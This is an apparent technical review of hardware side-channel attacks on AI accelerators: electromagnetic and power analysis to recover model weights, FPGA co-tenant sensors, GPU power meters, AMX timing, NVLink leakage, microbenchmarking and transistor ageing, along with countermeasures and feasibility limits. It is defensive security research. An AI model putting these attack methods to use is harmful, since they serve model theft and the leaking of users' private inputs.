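*Kraken* describes a test at a distance on an intact RTX 4090 running Llama 3.2 1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. The researchers tuned a radio receiver to the card's clock frequency of 2,565 MHz. They found a signal related to the weights with the antenna 25 cm away, and also at 100 cm through a pane of glass.

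The length of the model's answer was the easiest thing to see in the radio signal. Each generated token produced a distinct burst of activity, so an eavesdropper could count the tokens generated in a user's session without knowing the model's weights.

The weights were much harder to recover. The researchers chose one weight in each of three matrices in the model's first layer and assumed that the attacker already knew the seven weights before it. That left 5,106 plausible values. They recorded each of 4,000 inputs 500 times. The true value ranked first for one matrix, fifth for another and twelfth for the third. The researchers describe the result as a proof of concept that is not yet practical.

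Without the seven known weights, the attacker would have to guess their combined contribution, a 32-bit number, along with each target weight, which multiplies the number of guesses by about four billion. The attacker would also have to hold part of the input constant while varying the rest. But a language model converts each token into a fixed list of numbers, so a user who chooses the words cannot choose those numbers freely.

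### Are billion-parameter models out of reach?

Adnan Siraj Rakin of Binghamton University argues that no existing side channel can "scalably and predictably recover" the parameters of models with billions of weights. He makes the argument in "Spilling the Neural Tea", an April 2026 post on Computer Architecture Today, the blog of a professional society for chip architects.

The experiments support him. The largest number of parameters recovered was 9,564, less than one percent of an image network that is tiny by current standards. *Kraken* recovered one exact value from the billion-parameter model, with a great deal of help.

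But getting suitable measurements is a bigger obstacle than the number of weights. An attacker can reuse the same traces for every weight in a layer, so a model a thousand times larger doesn't need a thousand times as many measurements of each layer. The computing also divides easily among machines. At *BarraCUDA*'s six minutes per weight, a billion weights would take one machine about 11,000 years, or 10,000 machines a little over a year, which a state could afford. That estimate assumes conditions nobody has achieved on a large model: known inputs at every layer, a clear signal from every part of the chip, and only one unknown weight at a time. The largest models also run across many chips, each of which would need its own probes.

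No one has demonstrated the attack on a data-centre GPU either. *BarraCUDA* predicts that it would work, at greater cost, with several probes covering the chip's processors. That is plausible, but *SoK*, a survey of such attacks by Horváth, Lauret and colleagues (2024), found that they depend heavily on the platform, so success on a Jetson board is weak evidence that the attack would work on an H100.

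An attacker might not need all of a model's weights. Many companies adapt an open model with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. For a matrix with 2,048 rows and columns, a typical adaptation might add about 33,000 numbers, compared with 4.2 million in the original matrix. *Kraken* suggests that an attacker who knows the open model could target only the additional weights, although its experiments did not extract any.

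Rakin proposes another shortcut. To get a model that behaves like the original, a thief may only need to learn rough facts about the weights, such as which are zero, which are negative and how many bits each one has, and then train a copy. This seems a more realistic threat to large models than exact recovery. Rakin calls for research on how much those facts would save compared with training a copy on the model's answers alone, which is still an open question.

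### Masking, shuffling and noise

Designers of smart cards have defended against power analysis since the 1990s. One of their simplest defences is to have the device replace its encryption key after a few uses, before an attacker has collected enough traces. This does not work for AI models, because a model uses the same weights for every customer, often for months, and an attacker can take another measurement with each query.

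Shuffling changes the order of operations from run to run, so a given value no longer appears at the same moment in each trace. Nagpal (2024), in *Countermeasures Against Power Analysis*, calculates that shuffling the 16 interchangeable steps in AES divides the correlation by 16 and multiplies the traces needed by 256. But an attacker who adds up the power at all 16 positions needs only 16 times as many traces as without shuffling. *Kraken* already does something similar, averaging over three to five clock cycles because the GPU's scheduling shifts the timing. A designer can also add dummy operations. Adding eight to the 16 real steps gives the attacker 24 positions to search, but increases the work in that part of the cipher by half.

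Masking splits each secret into random parts, called shares, and computes with each share separately. For example, a chip could replace a weight of 5 with 12 and −7, multiply the input by each and add the results. It draws new shares for every run, so the power used to process one share is unrelated to the weight. The attacker has to combine the signals from both shares, and the resulting correlation is at most roughly the product of their separate correlations. Two correlations of 0.1 become at most 0.01, which raises the number of traces needed from 2,800 to at least 280,000. Masking requires at least twice as many multiplications and twice as many weights to be fetched from memory, plus extra work for the steps between layers that are not simple sums.

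Adding noise is less efficient. Making an attack take 100 times as many traces requires random variation ten times as large as what is already there, which wastes a lot of power on a chip that draws hundreds of watts. Designers can also pair every wire with one that carries the opposite value, so that the total switching stays constant. Nagpal says this takes a lot of chip area, slows the chip considerably and is expensive to develop, and small manufacturing differences still leave a signal that a well-placed probe can detect. *Hardware Countermeasures against DPA* (Mangard, 2004) shows how to calculate the effect of such measures on the number of traces an attacker needs, so designers can compare combinations before building the chip.

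None of the three teams that attacked AI chips built a protected version, so they did not measure the overhead of these defences on a GPU or TPU. The *BarraCUDA* paper says only that masking would slow the computation. It also suggests, but does not test, a defence with less overhead for 16-bit models. The chip normally adds a secret constant, the bias, at the end of each sum. If it started from the bias instead, an attacker would have to guess the bias and the first weight together, which means up to four billion combinations.

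NVIDIA acknowledged the *BarraCUDA* findings and advised users to prevent physical access. Horvath and colleagues write in *Kraken* that metal shielding would be enough to protect against measurements from a distance, with no change to the computation. Shielding would not stop a technician who can open the server and place a probe inside the shield.

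## Can a tenant measure another tenant's power use from inside the cloud?

Researchers have found ways for a remote tenant to detect another tenant's power use without a probe or antenna near the machine. A tenant who shares an FPGA can build a circuit that responds to a neighbour's current. Some machines contain power or current meters that any program can read. Some processors cut power to idle units, and a program can time the delay when the power returns. All of these methods have worked in experiments, but most experiments gave the attacker a kind of access that large clouds do not normally sell.

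### Sensing a neighbour's current on an FPGA

The power wiring that circuits on an FPGA share has resistance and inductance, so the voltage falls slightly whenever one of them draws more current:

voltage drop = resistance × current + inductance × rate of change of current

Because the shared power wiring has inductance, a sudden burst of activity causes a sharp voltage dip that briefly slows every circuit connected to it. To measure the dip, a tenant sends a signal through a long chain of logic gates in their own part of the FPGA and checks how far it travels in a fixed time. If it travels less far than usual, the voltage has dropped, probably because a neighbour is drawing more current. This circuit, called a time-to-digital converter, can take tens of millions of readings a second, enough to replace an oscilloscope in power analysis. It needs no connection to the neighbour's logic beyond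 the shared power wiring, so keeping the tenants' logic apart does not stop it.

Most early demonstrations used development boards in laboratories. Glamočanin, Coulon and colleagues (2020), in *Are Cloud FPGAs Really Vulnerable to Power Analysis Attacks?*, tried the method on an FPGA in a rented Amazon F1 machine. They placed an AES encryption circuit and a sensor on the same FPGA, separated by a column of unused blocks.

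The signal was so small that the sensor, which could report values from 1 to 159, gave only five different readings, all between 113 and 121. Even so, averaging 100 recordings made all ten rounds of the cipher visible, and 500,000 recordings were enough to recover the whole key. By the rule of thumb n ≈ 28/ρ², where n is the number of recordings and ρ is the correlation, that many recordings are enough to detect a correlation of about 0.0075.

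The team repeated the attack 30 times, restarting the rented machine each time, which may have given them a different FPGA. They recovered the whole key in 42% of attempts, and they attribute the variation to differences in manufacturing and temperature. *Temperature Impact on Remote Power Side-Channel Attacks on Shared FPGAs* found that correlation attacks succeed less often as the surroundings get warmer. It also warns that attacks based on machine learning can seem more effective than they are if researchers ignore temperature, presumably because a classifier can learn the conditions of a recording instead of the secret.

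So Amazon's hardware carries a usable signal, but the experiment did not involve two customers. Glamočanin and colleagues rented the whole FPGA, built both the cipher circuit and the sensor, and had the cipher circuit trigger the sensor's recording.

### Recovering model structure and images

Zhang, Yasaei and colleagues used on-chip sensors to work out the structure of neural networks (*Stealing Neural Network Structure through Remote FPGA Side-channel Analysis*, 2021). They ran the victim's network and the sensors on a ZedBoard, a small development board. Between layers, the FPGA waits for the processor to send the next layer's settings and weights. Power use falls during the wait, which shows where each layer begins and ends.

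Within a layer, power use reflects the amount of work, which depends on the layer's size. In a fully connected layer, every unit takes input from every unit in the layer before:

multiplications = units in the previous layer × units in this layer

A convolutional layer slides small filters across an image:

multiplications = output width² × filter width² × input channels × number of filters

The researchers trained classifiers on recordings of known layers, then used them to identify the type and settings of each layer in the victim's network. The classifiers got more than 90% of these right for each of three networks. They got 94.52% right for VGG16, an image-recognition network for which an attacker guessing blindly would face about 5.4 trillion possible structures. The attack did not recover weights or the connections in networks that branch, and it could recognise only settings that had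 appeared in its training data.

*ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* (Etim, Erol and Szefer, October 2026) uses a similar sensor to recover the images a user submits. The victim circuit applied one filter from the first layer of VGG-19, a close relative of VGG16, to 224 × 224 pixel photographs. The circuit generally draws more current when it processes pixels whose binary values contain more 1s, so the sensor's readings trace a rough version of the picture.

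The paper presents full-size colour reconstructions, but only some of the colour comes from the victim's chip. If the chip processes red, green and blue one after another, the attacker can record each separately and recover the real colours. Faster designs commonly process all three at once, so the attacker gets a single combined signal. This signal gives a greyscale picture, and a machine-learning program fills in plausible colours. On average, the added colour did not make the pictures any closer to the originals.

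On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the reconstructions averaged 0.42. The low resolution explains some of the loss, since shrinking the originals to the same resolution and enlarging them again lowers the score to 0.78.

An attacker might only want to know what an image shows. Etim and colleagues trained classifiers on images after replacing each pixel's value with the number of 1s in its binary form. In a software test with perfect counts, the classifiers chose the right category out of 1,000 for 59% to 74% of 50,000 images. With real sensor readings, the best single classifier got four of nine images right. None of the classifiers recognised any of the three low-contrast images.

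The conditions also favoured the attacker. The researchers amplified the victim's power signal and slowed its clock to 25 MHz, whereas AI accelerators on cloud FPGAs typically run at 100 to 300 MHz. They left out the rest of the neural network and had no other tenant active. The victim had to process the same image more than once because the sensor's buffer could hold readings for only half an image.

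Measuring one image took about 33 minutes, nearly all of it spent moving data over a slow connection, which a better board would fix. The victim's clock speed is probably a harder problem. The sensor took 50 million readings a second, so with a victim running at 200 MHz it would get only one reading for every four clock cycles. Faster sensors exist, but nobody has yet shown that they would make this attack work at that speed.

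The team also tested a defence that replaces each pixel value with a nearby one that has a different number of 1s in binary. It reduced the victim's accuracy far more than the attacker's. Even at the mildest setting, the accuracy of a VGG-19 victim model fell from 72.4% to 28.5%, while that of the attacker's VGG-19 classifier fell only from 63.6% to 60.6%.

### Does any large cloud put two customers on one FPGA?

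Tenants apparently can't measure each other's power use from inside the cloud. Etim and colleagues report that Amazon gives each FPGA to one tenant at a time, both in F1 and in its successor F2, which became generally available in December 2024. To test their attack, Zhang, Yasaei and colleagues looked for a cloud that shared FPGAs between customers, but found none. Amazon also doesn't support the self-looping circuits that their sensors used, although the sensor in the F1 experiment didn't need them.

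Academic researchers continue to design systems that let customers share an FPGA, because a customer who needs only part of a chip leaves the rest idle. The attack depends mainly on this kind of sharing, which large providers do not currently offer. If one did, the F1 experiment would be good evidence of a real risk.

Customers who rent whole FPGAs are still not completely separated, because several boards may share a power supply. In *C3APSULe*, Giechaskiel, Rasmussen and Szefer (2020) used a shared supply to send data between FPGA boards and from a CPU or GPU to an FPGA. This is a covert channel, in which one program deliberately varies its power use and a receiver on another board detects the changes. Someone who had already planted a program in a victim's machine could use this channel to get data out without a network connection. Reading a neighbour's model through the power supply would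 probably be much harder, because the neighbour's program would not be varying its power use to send data.

### Meters that software can read

Manufacturers install current and power meters so that operators can detect faults and manage energy use. In *AmpereBleed*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues exploited the meters on the ZCU102, an embedded development board that combines ARM processor cores with an FPGA. The board has 18 meters, and an ordinary program on the processor can read the FPGA's current to the nearest milliamp, with a new value every 35 milliseconds. The attacker needs no circuit on the FPGA, so the attack works even when the victim has the whole FPGA.

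In the main test, the FPGA ran one image-recognition model repeatedly for five seconds. A classifier then had to identify the model from among 39 known ones. Random guessing would be correct 2.6% of the time.

| Reading | Models identified correctly |
|---|---|
| FPGA current | 99.7% |
| FPGA power | 98.9% |
| Memory current | 95.8% |
| Current of the main processor cores | 83.7% |
| FPGA voltage | 11.6% |

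Voltage was a poor measure of power use because the board keeps it almost constant while the current varies. Stabilizing the voltage, which designers do to weaken on-chip delay sensors, therefore does not protect against a tenant who can read a current meter.

The attack picks from a list of models that the attacker has already measured. It does not recover weights, and it could at best match an unlisted model to a similar one on the list. The researchers also tried 17 encryption keys on the same board and could tell how many 1s each contained, but not where they were.

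The attacker's program must run on the processor attached to the victim's FPGA, which would not normally be possible on a rented cloud FPGA. It might get there through malware or a malicious update, which is more plausible in a car or a medical device that contains this kind of chip. Restricting the power meters to administrators would stop the attack as demonstrated, but it would also interfere with harmless monitoring programs and require an update to every existing device.

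NVIDIA's GPUs have a similar meter, which programs read through a software library called NVML. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) compared the meter's readings with those of a smart plug on a workstation. For ordinary workloads, each extra watt on the GPU's meter corresponded to 0.97 watts at the wall, so the meter tracks changes in total power well.

But it is far too slow to replace an oscilloscope. According to *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026), each power reading is an average over one second, during which a modern GPU goes through more than a billion clock cycles. An attacker could not isolate a single multiplication in such an average, but can still see broad differences between jobs. The survey *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (2025) describes several attacks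 that used NVIDIA's standard monitoring tool to recognise the architecture of image networks, one of them explicitly without extra privileges. Other attacks did the same for networks running on Intel processors, using those chips' energy counters.

When a customer rents a whole GPU, its power meter shows only that customer's use. When several tenants share a GPU through partitions, the readily available power figure still covers the whole GPU, so *On the Partitioning of GPU Power among Multi-Instances* (2025) develops ways to estimate how much of an A100's power each MIG partition uses. A program that can read the total can therefore measure the combined power use of every tenant on the chip.

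### Inferring a user's age from a GPU's power

In November 2026, *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (Fu, Liu and colleagues) reported an attack that used this total. The attacker had an ordinary account on a server with an A100, a data-centre GPU, and ran nothing on the GPU itself. A language model ran in one MIG partition. The attacker used the power of the whole device to infer the age of the person whose text the model had read.

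The attack depends on how some recent language models store a conversation. Most models keep a separate record of every token, but these compress much of the history into a fixed-size set of numbers. Those numbers affect how the model processes later text, including which of its "experts" it uses. Experts are separate subnetworks, and a mixture-of-experts model runs only some of them for each token. Two users can submit the same harmless sentence and cause different computations because their earlier conversations differed. Repeating the sentence many times produces a difference in power use that even a slow meter can detect.

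The attacker needed a level of control that an outsider would rarely have. They knew the model and had studied it using text from people whose ages they knew. The service in the experiment also let them add public text to the victim's session, and they calibrated their readings against reference conversations during the same session. The victims were synthetic authors in a research dataset. The result shows that private information can affect a GPU's total power enough to measure.

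The attacker also needs an account on the server. A customer of a large cloud usually gets a virtual machine and has no account on the system that runs it, so the attack is more likely on university clusters or at companies whose staff share a server. An earlier attack, Energon, used GPU power and temperature readings to identify the family and settings of language models. Fu and colleagues report that NVIDIA then recommended turning off these readings on GPUs that use MIG or confidential computing. If a provider follows this advice, neither attack can get the readings it uses.

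### Timing a unit after its power returns

Power management can also reveal activity through timing, with no need for a power meter. Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues (2025), in *GATEBLEED*, studied Intel's Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX), a matrix-multiplying unit in the cores of recent Xeon server processors. They used a Xeon Gold 5420+, so the results concern a CPU with a built-in AI unit, not a separate accelerator such as a GPU.

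To save energy, the processor cuts power to AMX in stages while the unit is idle. A multiplication takes about 50 clock cycles if the unit has just been used. As the idle period grows, this rises in steps to about 600, 6,000, 9,000 and 20,000 cycles. An attacker whose program runs on the same core can time their own multiplication. If it finishes quickly, the victim's program has probably used AMX recently. Fixing the processor's clock frequency, which stops some other timing attacks based on power, doesn't stop this one.

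The researchers used the delay for membership inference, finding out whether an example was in a model's training data. Their test model was a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It had 24 layers but stopped after 12 if it was already confident of its answer. Models tend to be more confident about examples they were trained on, so an early stop suggests that the example was in the training data. The attack was right 81% of the time, identifying 78% of the training examples and wrongly flagging 16% of the others. A model that always ran all its layers would not give this signal.

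They also tried to find out which expert a mixture-of-experts model had chosen. The model had only two, one with 24 layers and the other with fewer. The widely quoted 100% accuracy applies only when the experts differed greatly in depth:

| Difference in layers between the two experts | Correct identifications |
|---|---|
| 8 or more | 100% |
| 6 | 96% |
| 4 | 82% |
| 3 | 69% |
| 2 | 46% |

The attack did no better than chance when the two experts differed by two layers. In Mixtral, the open model on which the researchers based their design, all the experts are the same size. The 100% figure is therefore weak evidence about how well the attack would work on such models, which also have more than two experts to tell apart.

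An attacker has to share a core with the victim to time AMX directly. Many cloud machines reserve their cores for one customer, but some cheaper ones let customers take turns on a core, so sharing a core is more realistic than sharing an FPGA. The delays are long enough to detect over a network. In one test, Kalyanapu and colleagues combined them with Spectre, a known weakness in how processors guess what to do next, and read data from a server one network hop away at about one bit every 15 seconds. That attack works only if the server already runs code with a suitable flaw.

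Intel confirmed the findings, and in June 2024 Lenovo released a firmware update for its servers that deals with the longest delays. Keeping AMX powered all the time would remove all the differences, but it increased power use by up to 12% in the researchers' tests. The researchers prefer to turn the unit off whenever the core switches between programs, which used 2% to 12% more power, depending on how often the core switched. They expect other units with similar power management, including the matrix units in GPUs, to leak the same way, but they tested only AMX.

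### Leakage between data-centre GPUs

Whole data-centre GPUs can still share the links that carry data between them. Attacks on these links measure traffic instead of power, but they work even when the two customers use different chips. In *NVBleed*, Zhang, Marquez and colleagues (2025) studied one such link, NVLink, on two older GPUs, the P100 in a local server and the V100 in Google Cloud. A program can detect another user's traffic by timing its own transfers or by reading counters that NVIDIA provides for performance tuning.

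The researchers put both users in one virtual machine and tried to recognise 18 programs, ten of them AI models. On a pair of V100s, their F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 97.8%. Timing alone gave 96.8%, so blocking the counters would have done little to stop the attack.

They also found leakage between virtual machines with separate GPUs. The counters on one machine's GPU changed with traffic inside the other machine, even though that traffic never used the link between them. The researchers used these changes to identify which of 50 animated characters the victim was rendering, with an F1 score of 88.6%.

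The team rented one Google server with four GPUs and divided it into two virtual machines themselves, so they did not attack another customer or show that Google would place two customers on linked GPUs. The attacker also needed an older driver that leaves the counters open, though cloud customers can generally install one in their own virtual machine. Blocking the counters should help more here, because the attacker could not create the congestion that the timing method requires. The team did not test newer versions of NVLink or NVSwitch, the switching chip that connects GPUs in larger servers.

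On more recent GPUs, the evidence comes mostly from MIG partitions. In Fu and colleagues' Veiled Pathways attack, a program in one partition reads the traffic on the shared PCIe link and identifies the language model running in another. On the GH200, Nazaraliyev and colleagues could tell AI workloads apart with around 90% accuracy from delays in moving memory. They could also learn something about a tenant's CPU work when that tenant was not using the GPU.

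Google rents its HBM GPUs whole, so any partitions on them would normally belong to one customer. If a provider gives partitions to different customers, turning off NVIDIA's readings would block Veiled Pathways but not the GH200 attack, which only times the attacker's own memory accesses.

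## How much of a chip's design can be recovered by measuring it?

A tenant who rents a whole accelerator has no neighbour to spy on but can still study the chip. A program can read the chip's cycle counter, run some instructions and read the counter again. This takes no special privileges, and the provider sees an ordinary job. Much of what outsiders know about the microarchitecture of NVIDIA's GPUs comes from these timing programs, called microbenchmarks.

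### What timing tests have found

GPUs hide delays by working on many instructions at once, so timing a batch of unrelated instructions doesn't give the delay of any one of them. Researchers therefore write chains in which each instruction uses the result of the one before. If a chain of 1,000 additions takes 4,000 cycles, one addition takes four cycles. To find the size of a cache, they read a block of data repeatedly and enlarge it until the average delay jumps because the block no longer fits in the cache.

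*Dissecting the NVIDIA Volta GPU Architecture via Microbenchmarking* (Jia, Maggioni and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to the generation that includes the V100. The team worked at Citadel, a financial company that wanted faster software. *Discovering the Turing T4 GPU Architecture with Microbenchmarks* (Jia, 2019) presented the cache layout, instruction delays and instruction encoding of the T4, a cloud GPU. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture with Microbenchmarks* (Jarmusch, Graddon and Chandrasekaran, 2025) compared the RTX 5080, a desktop card from the Blackwell generation, with the H100.

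*Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran, 2025) tested the B200, a data-centre GPU. NVIDIA has announced the chip's hardware engine for decompressing data, but has not documented all its limits. The researchers gave the engine 100 MB datasets in seven formats, and its output ranged from 84 GB per second for gzip to 539 GB per second for ANS. A competitor can learn from these results how fast its own engine needs to be, but not how NVIDIA built theirs.

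Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Memory Hierarchy of Modern NVIDIA GPUs for Accurate Simulation*, examined the caches of the H100, H20, A800 and RTX 4090 in more detail. NVIDIA publishes the capacity of its caches but not the rules for where data is placed in them. The team recovered some of these rules by loading one piece of data, loading others, and timing a second read of the first piece.

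On the H20, a second read took 31 cycles if the data was still in the first-level cache. The data stayed there after three other pieces that competed for the same slot were loaded, but a fourth pushed it out, so each slot holds four pieces. The cache has 512 slots, and the chip selects one by combining digits of the data's address. The researchers worked out the rule by comparing addresses that differed in a single digit, and it gave the right slot for all 15,873 addresses they checked.

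The official documentation gives 256 KiB for the memory that the first-level cache shares with a program's working space, but the team could find only 249 KiB under every setting.

Wang and colleagues could not determine one rule, the one for choosing what to discard when a section of the cache is full. The cache has four sections. If the slot for new data has room but its section does not, the chip discards something from another slot in that section, even if the other sections have space. In 13,500 repetitions, the slots that filled first lost data about 2.5 times as often as those that filled last.

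Researchers who measured GPUs added their findings to a widely used simulator, which reduced the average error in its performance predictions from about 32% to 22%. The remaining error suggests that outsiders still can't describe these chips completely, although some of it probably comes from simplifications in the simulator.

Such tests require control over the chip's machine instructions, because NVIDIA's compiler would rearrange a carefully ordered series of reads. NVIDIA provides no tool for writing those instructions, so the team extended an unofficial one. A TPU would probably be harder to study this way, since Google keeps much of the TPU-specific part of its compiler closed.

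### Theft or lawful study?

NVIDIA has treated timing tests as a service to its customers. The Volta report thanks the company for its "support and cooperation", and its lead author previewed the results at NVIDIA's conference in March 2018. NVIDIA's website advertises the T4 talk as a "deep dive into previously undisclosed architectural details". *Dissecting the Turing GPU Architecture through Microbenchmarking* (2019), the slides for that talk, explains that programmers sometimes can't reach a chip's top speed without such details. For example, arithmetic slows down when an instruction needs several values from the same group of registers, the small stores that hold the numbers in use.

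Measuring a GPU that anyone can buy is almost certainly lawful, since US law allows reverse engineering of a lawfully bought product. NVIDIA would also struggle to claim that it keeps the results secret after helping researchers present them.

The law is less clear for a chip such as Google's TPU, which outsiders mostly rent. Someone who times operations on a rented chip to learn its design may break a contract that forbids reverse engineering. It is less settled whether the breach would also make the measurement trade-secret theft.

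### Telling eight known designs apart

Timing tests of this kind work when the attacker can run programs on the target hardware. On a shared FPGA, the accelerator may belong to another tenant, and the attacker then has to infer its design from the power it draws. Lomet, Salvador and colleagues (2025), in *Side-Channel Extraction of Dataflow AI Accelerator Hardware Parameters*, did this for accelerators built with FINN, a public framework that turns a neural network into an FPGA circuit.

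FINN's users choose how many processing elements work in parallel and how many bits represent each number. Lomet and colleagues built eight versions of one accelerator, combining four degrees of parallelism with two precisions, 4-bit and 6-bit. Each version ran on a small development board, the PYNQ-Z2, and executed a five-layer network that recognises handwritten digits. An on-chip voltage sensor recorded each version 800 times. The researchers trained classifiers on 5,120 of the recordings and tested them on the other 1,280.

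Parallelism is easy to recognise because an accelerator with eight times as many processing elements repeats its pattern of activity eight times as often. Precision is harder. From a single recording, the better classifier identified the degree of parallelism 99.7% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and the precision 93.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Averaging four recordings helped even though each came from different input images, because the effects of the images partly cancelled out while the rhythm stayed the same.

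| Classifier | Recordings averaged | Average accuracy | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 1 | 91.8% | 337 ms |
| Nearest neighbours | 4 | 96.8% | 703 ms |
| Random forest | 1 | 96.7% | 421 ms |
| Random forest | 4 | 99.96% | 790 ms |

The paper's abstract reports an accuracy above 95% in 337 ms, but its detailed results list 91.8% for that time. The reported times also exclude the time needed to make the recordings and copy them off the board.

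The attacker in this experiment knew the framework, the network and all eight candidates, and had measured every candidate in advance. Their sensor was on the same FPGA as the victim's accelerator and ran in step with its clock. Large clouds do not normally put two customers on one FPGA, so a remote attacker would rarely be able to place a sensor there.

All five layers also used the same settings. If each layer could have its own, there would be 8⁵, or 32,768, possible versions, and recording each 800 times would take about 26 million recordings. An attacker might avoid this by identifying the layers separately, but FINN runs them all at once, so their power signals overlap.

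Lomet and colleagues describe only one board, which leaves open whether a classifier trained on one copy would work on another. *Methods for Security and Functional Safety in Reconfigurable AI Accelerators*, a doctoral thesis by Meyers (2026), suggests that it might. Meyers also recovered the parallelism of FPGA accelerators from power traces, and reports that the attacks worked across different copies of the hardware and different operating conditions.

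### Measuring an encrypted accelerator

AMD-Xilinx's deep learning processing unit (DPU) is a commercial accelerator design that customers load onto the company's FPGAs. It is a harder target than a FINN accelerator because its source code is not openly readable. Gongye, Luo and colleagues studied the DPU through its electromagnetic emissions in a 2024 paper for the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy.

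Lomet and colleagues report that they recovered the DPU's structure and schedule. Their results covered details that a simple list of eight candidates would not have supplied: how the DPU cuts an input into pieces, how many pixels and channels it processes in parallel, and which parts of the hardware handle which channels. (A channel is one layer of an image, such as its red values, or one of the many filtered versions a network produces from it.)

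Horváth and colleagues measured emissions from a commercial Xilinx accelerator as it ran two layers that needed the same number of multiplications, one with filters of 3 by 4 pixels and the other with filters of 4 by 3. The emissions were visibly different, so the hardware apparently handles height and width differently. Someone who can choose the workload could run many such comparisons and gradually infer how the accelerator divides its work.

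Gongye and colleagues also attacked the model running on the DPU. They recovered the number and types of layers, the filter sizes and 8-bit weights, according to the survey by Horváth and colleagues. Knowing the schedule helps an attacker recover the weights, because the attacker has to predict which multiplications happen when. In the survey's general description of such attacks, the attacker is close to the hardware, has an identical device to practise on and faces no countermeasures. A remote tenant with no sensor near the accelerator could not carry out the same attack.

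A schedule contains much less information than the RTL, the circuit's source code, and two engineers could write quite different RTL that follows the same schedule. However, AMD-Xilinx distributes the DPU's RTL on GitHub as an encrypted file, and *Evil from Within* (2023) describes recovering, altering and re-encrypting it as feasible. The paper also shows where a hidden malicious circuit could be added, in the part of the DPU that loads data. Attacking the file is therefore a better way to get the DPU's source code than measuring the chip.

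### Reading old values from aged transistors

*Pentimento* (Drewes, Althoff and colleagues, 2023) used transistor ageing to detect values that an earlier design had held on a cloud FPGA, even after Amazon had erased the chip. A transistor under constant voltage gradually traps electric charge in its insulating layer, which makes it switch more slowly. A wire that carries a 1 for days ages different transistors from a wire that carries a 0, and this affects how fast a rising signal travels along the wire compared with a falling one.

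Erasing the FPGA removes the old values but does not reverse the ageing, which takes tens or hundreds of hours to fade. The next tenant can load a circuit that times signals along the same wires.

Drewes and colleagues first held random values on 64 wires of a new board for 200 hours in an oven at 60 °C. This shifted the timing by one or two picoseconds (trillionths of a second) on wires that a signal normally crosses in 1,000 picoseconds, and by 10 or 11 picoseconds on wires ten times as long. On a rented Amazon F1 machine, whose FPGA may have been several years old, the shifts were at most 0.2 picoseconds on the shorter wires and 2 picoseconds on the longer ones.

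In the test closest to spying on an earlier tenant, the researchers left 64 bits on an F1 FPGA for 200 hours without taking measurements, then measured the wires hourly for 25 hours. Wires that had held a 1 drifted differently from those that had held a 0. The paper plots the drift but gives no error rate, so it is unclear how many of the 64 bits an attacker would get right.

A real attacker would have to get the same FPGA soon after the victim released it. Drewes and colleagues think this is possible because Amazon often had few F1 machines left in a region, so a customer who rented all the remaining ones would probably receive the victim's FPGA next.

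The method also threatens companies that sell FPGA designs. Amazon let customers rent such designs without seeing the bitstream, the file that configures the FPGA, and promised that "no FPGA internal design code is exposed". A customer could run a rented design for 200 hours, pausing it regularly to measure the wires. The customer controls the FPGA throughout, so they can measure the wires before the ageing begins and don't have to find a machine that someone else has just released.

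An attacker measuring the chip would learn only the constants stored in the design, such as encryption keys or a model's weights, and only if they already knew which wire carries each bit. Public tools such as FINN make that knowledge plausible for some designs, but for a secret circuit the attacker would need a leaked layout or help from its designer.

The test wires were also long. The shortest had a delay of 1,000 picoseconds. Drewes and colleagues examined 20 groups of security-sensitive wires in OpenTitan, an open-source security chip, and found an average delay under 600 picoseconds in 13 of them. Designers can reduce the risk further by regularly changing or inverting stored values. The attack does not work on a GPU, because a tenant can't connect a timing circuit to a chosen wire.

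### How many bits does a measurement yield?

One way to compare these results with the size of a design is to count bits. A bit settles one choice between two equally likely possibilities, so the number needed to pick out one design from a list is:

bits = log₂(number of possible designs)

Identifying one of eight FINN accelerators takes log₂ 8, or 3 bits. The rule that maps addresses to slots in the GPU cache is longer, at up to 270 bits. The chip numbers the 512 slots with nine binary digits and calculates each digit from some selection of 30 address digits. Recording which address digits are used takes 30 bits for each of the nine.

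Counting just one bit per transistor gives a rough idea of the size of a chip's design. The V100 has 21 billion transistors (Larkin, 2018, *NVIDIA Volta Architecture*), and the B200 has 208 billion.

| Information | Bits |
|---|---|
| Which of eight FINN accelerators is running | 3 |
| Values on 64 aged FPGA wires, if the attacker gets them all right | 64 |
| Address rule of a GPU's first-level cache | At most 270 |
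| V100, at one bit per transistor | 21 billion |
| B200, at one bit per transistor | 208 billion |

A factory needs more than one bit per transistor, since the layout has to give each transistor's position, size and connections. But a GPU is very repetitive. The B200 contains 148 copies of its main processor, which a designer only has to describe once, and caches repeat the same memory cell many millions of times.

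The gap remains large even if all the repetition is removed. Suppose the RTL of a large accelerator were ten million lines long and compressed to ten bytes a line. That would be 800 million bits, about three million times as many as in the cache rule. The assumed figures could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction without changing the conclusion.

Longer recordings alone would not be enough to recover a full design. Each FINN recording contained about 129,000 readings but revealed only three bits of the design, because the attacker could only match it to designs they had already measured. The cache rule was easier to work out in full because it splits into separate yes-or-no questions that an attacker can answer with a timing test. Most of a chip's circuitry does not split up so easily, and much of it never affects anything that a program can time.

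A few bits can still be valuable when the rest of the design is public. FINN's source code is public, so an attacker who knows the network and learns the three missing bits can run FINN and generate a very similar circuit, apart from any weights they don't have. Nobody has published a comparable generator for a leading GPU.

Small facts about hardware also help with other attacks. Etim and colleagues point out that a circuit's parallelism and scheduling shape its power trace, so knowing both helps an attacker recover a customer's inputs or weights. An attacker who wants to flip bits in a GPU's memory has to work out how addresses map to the memory chips, much as Wang and colleagues did for the cache.

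### Which layers can measurement reach?

| Method | Hardware tested | Attacker's position | Secret obtained | Layer of the design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing tests | Desktop and data-centre GPUs | Remote tenant, or owner of the chip | Cache organisation, address rules, instruction delays | Parts of the microarchitecture |
| Power recordings of FINN accelerators | Small FPGA board | Co-tenant with a sensor on the same FPGA | Degree of parallelism and precision | Settings of a known architecture |
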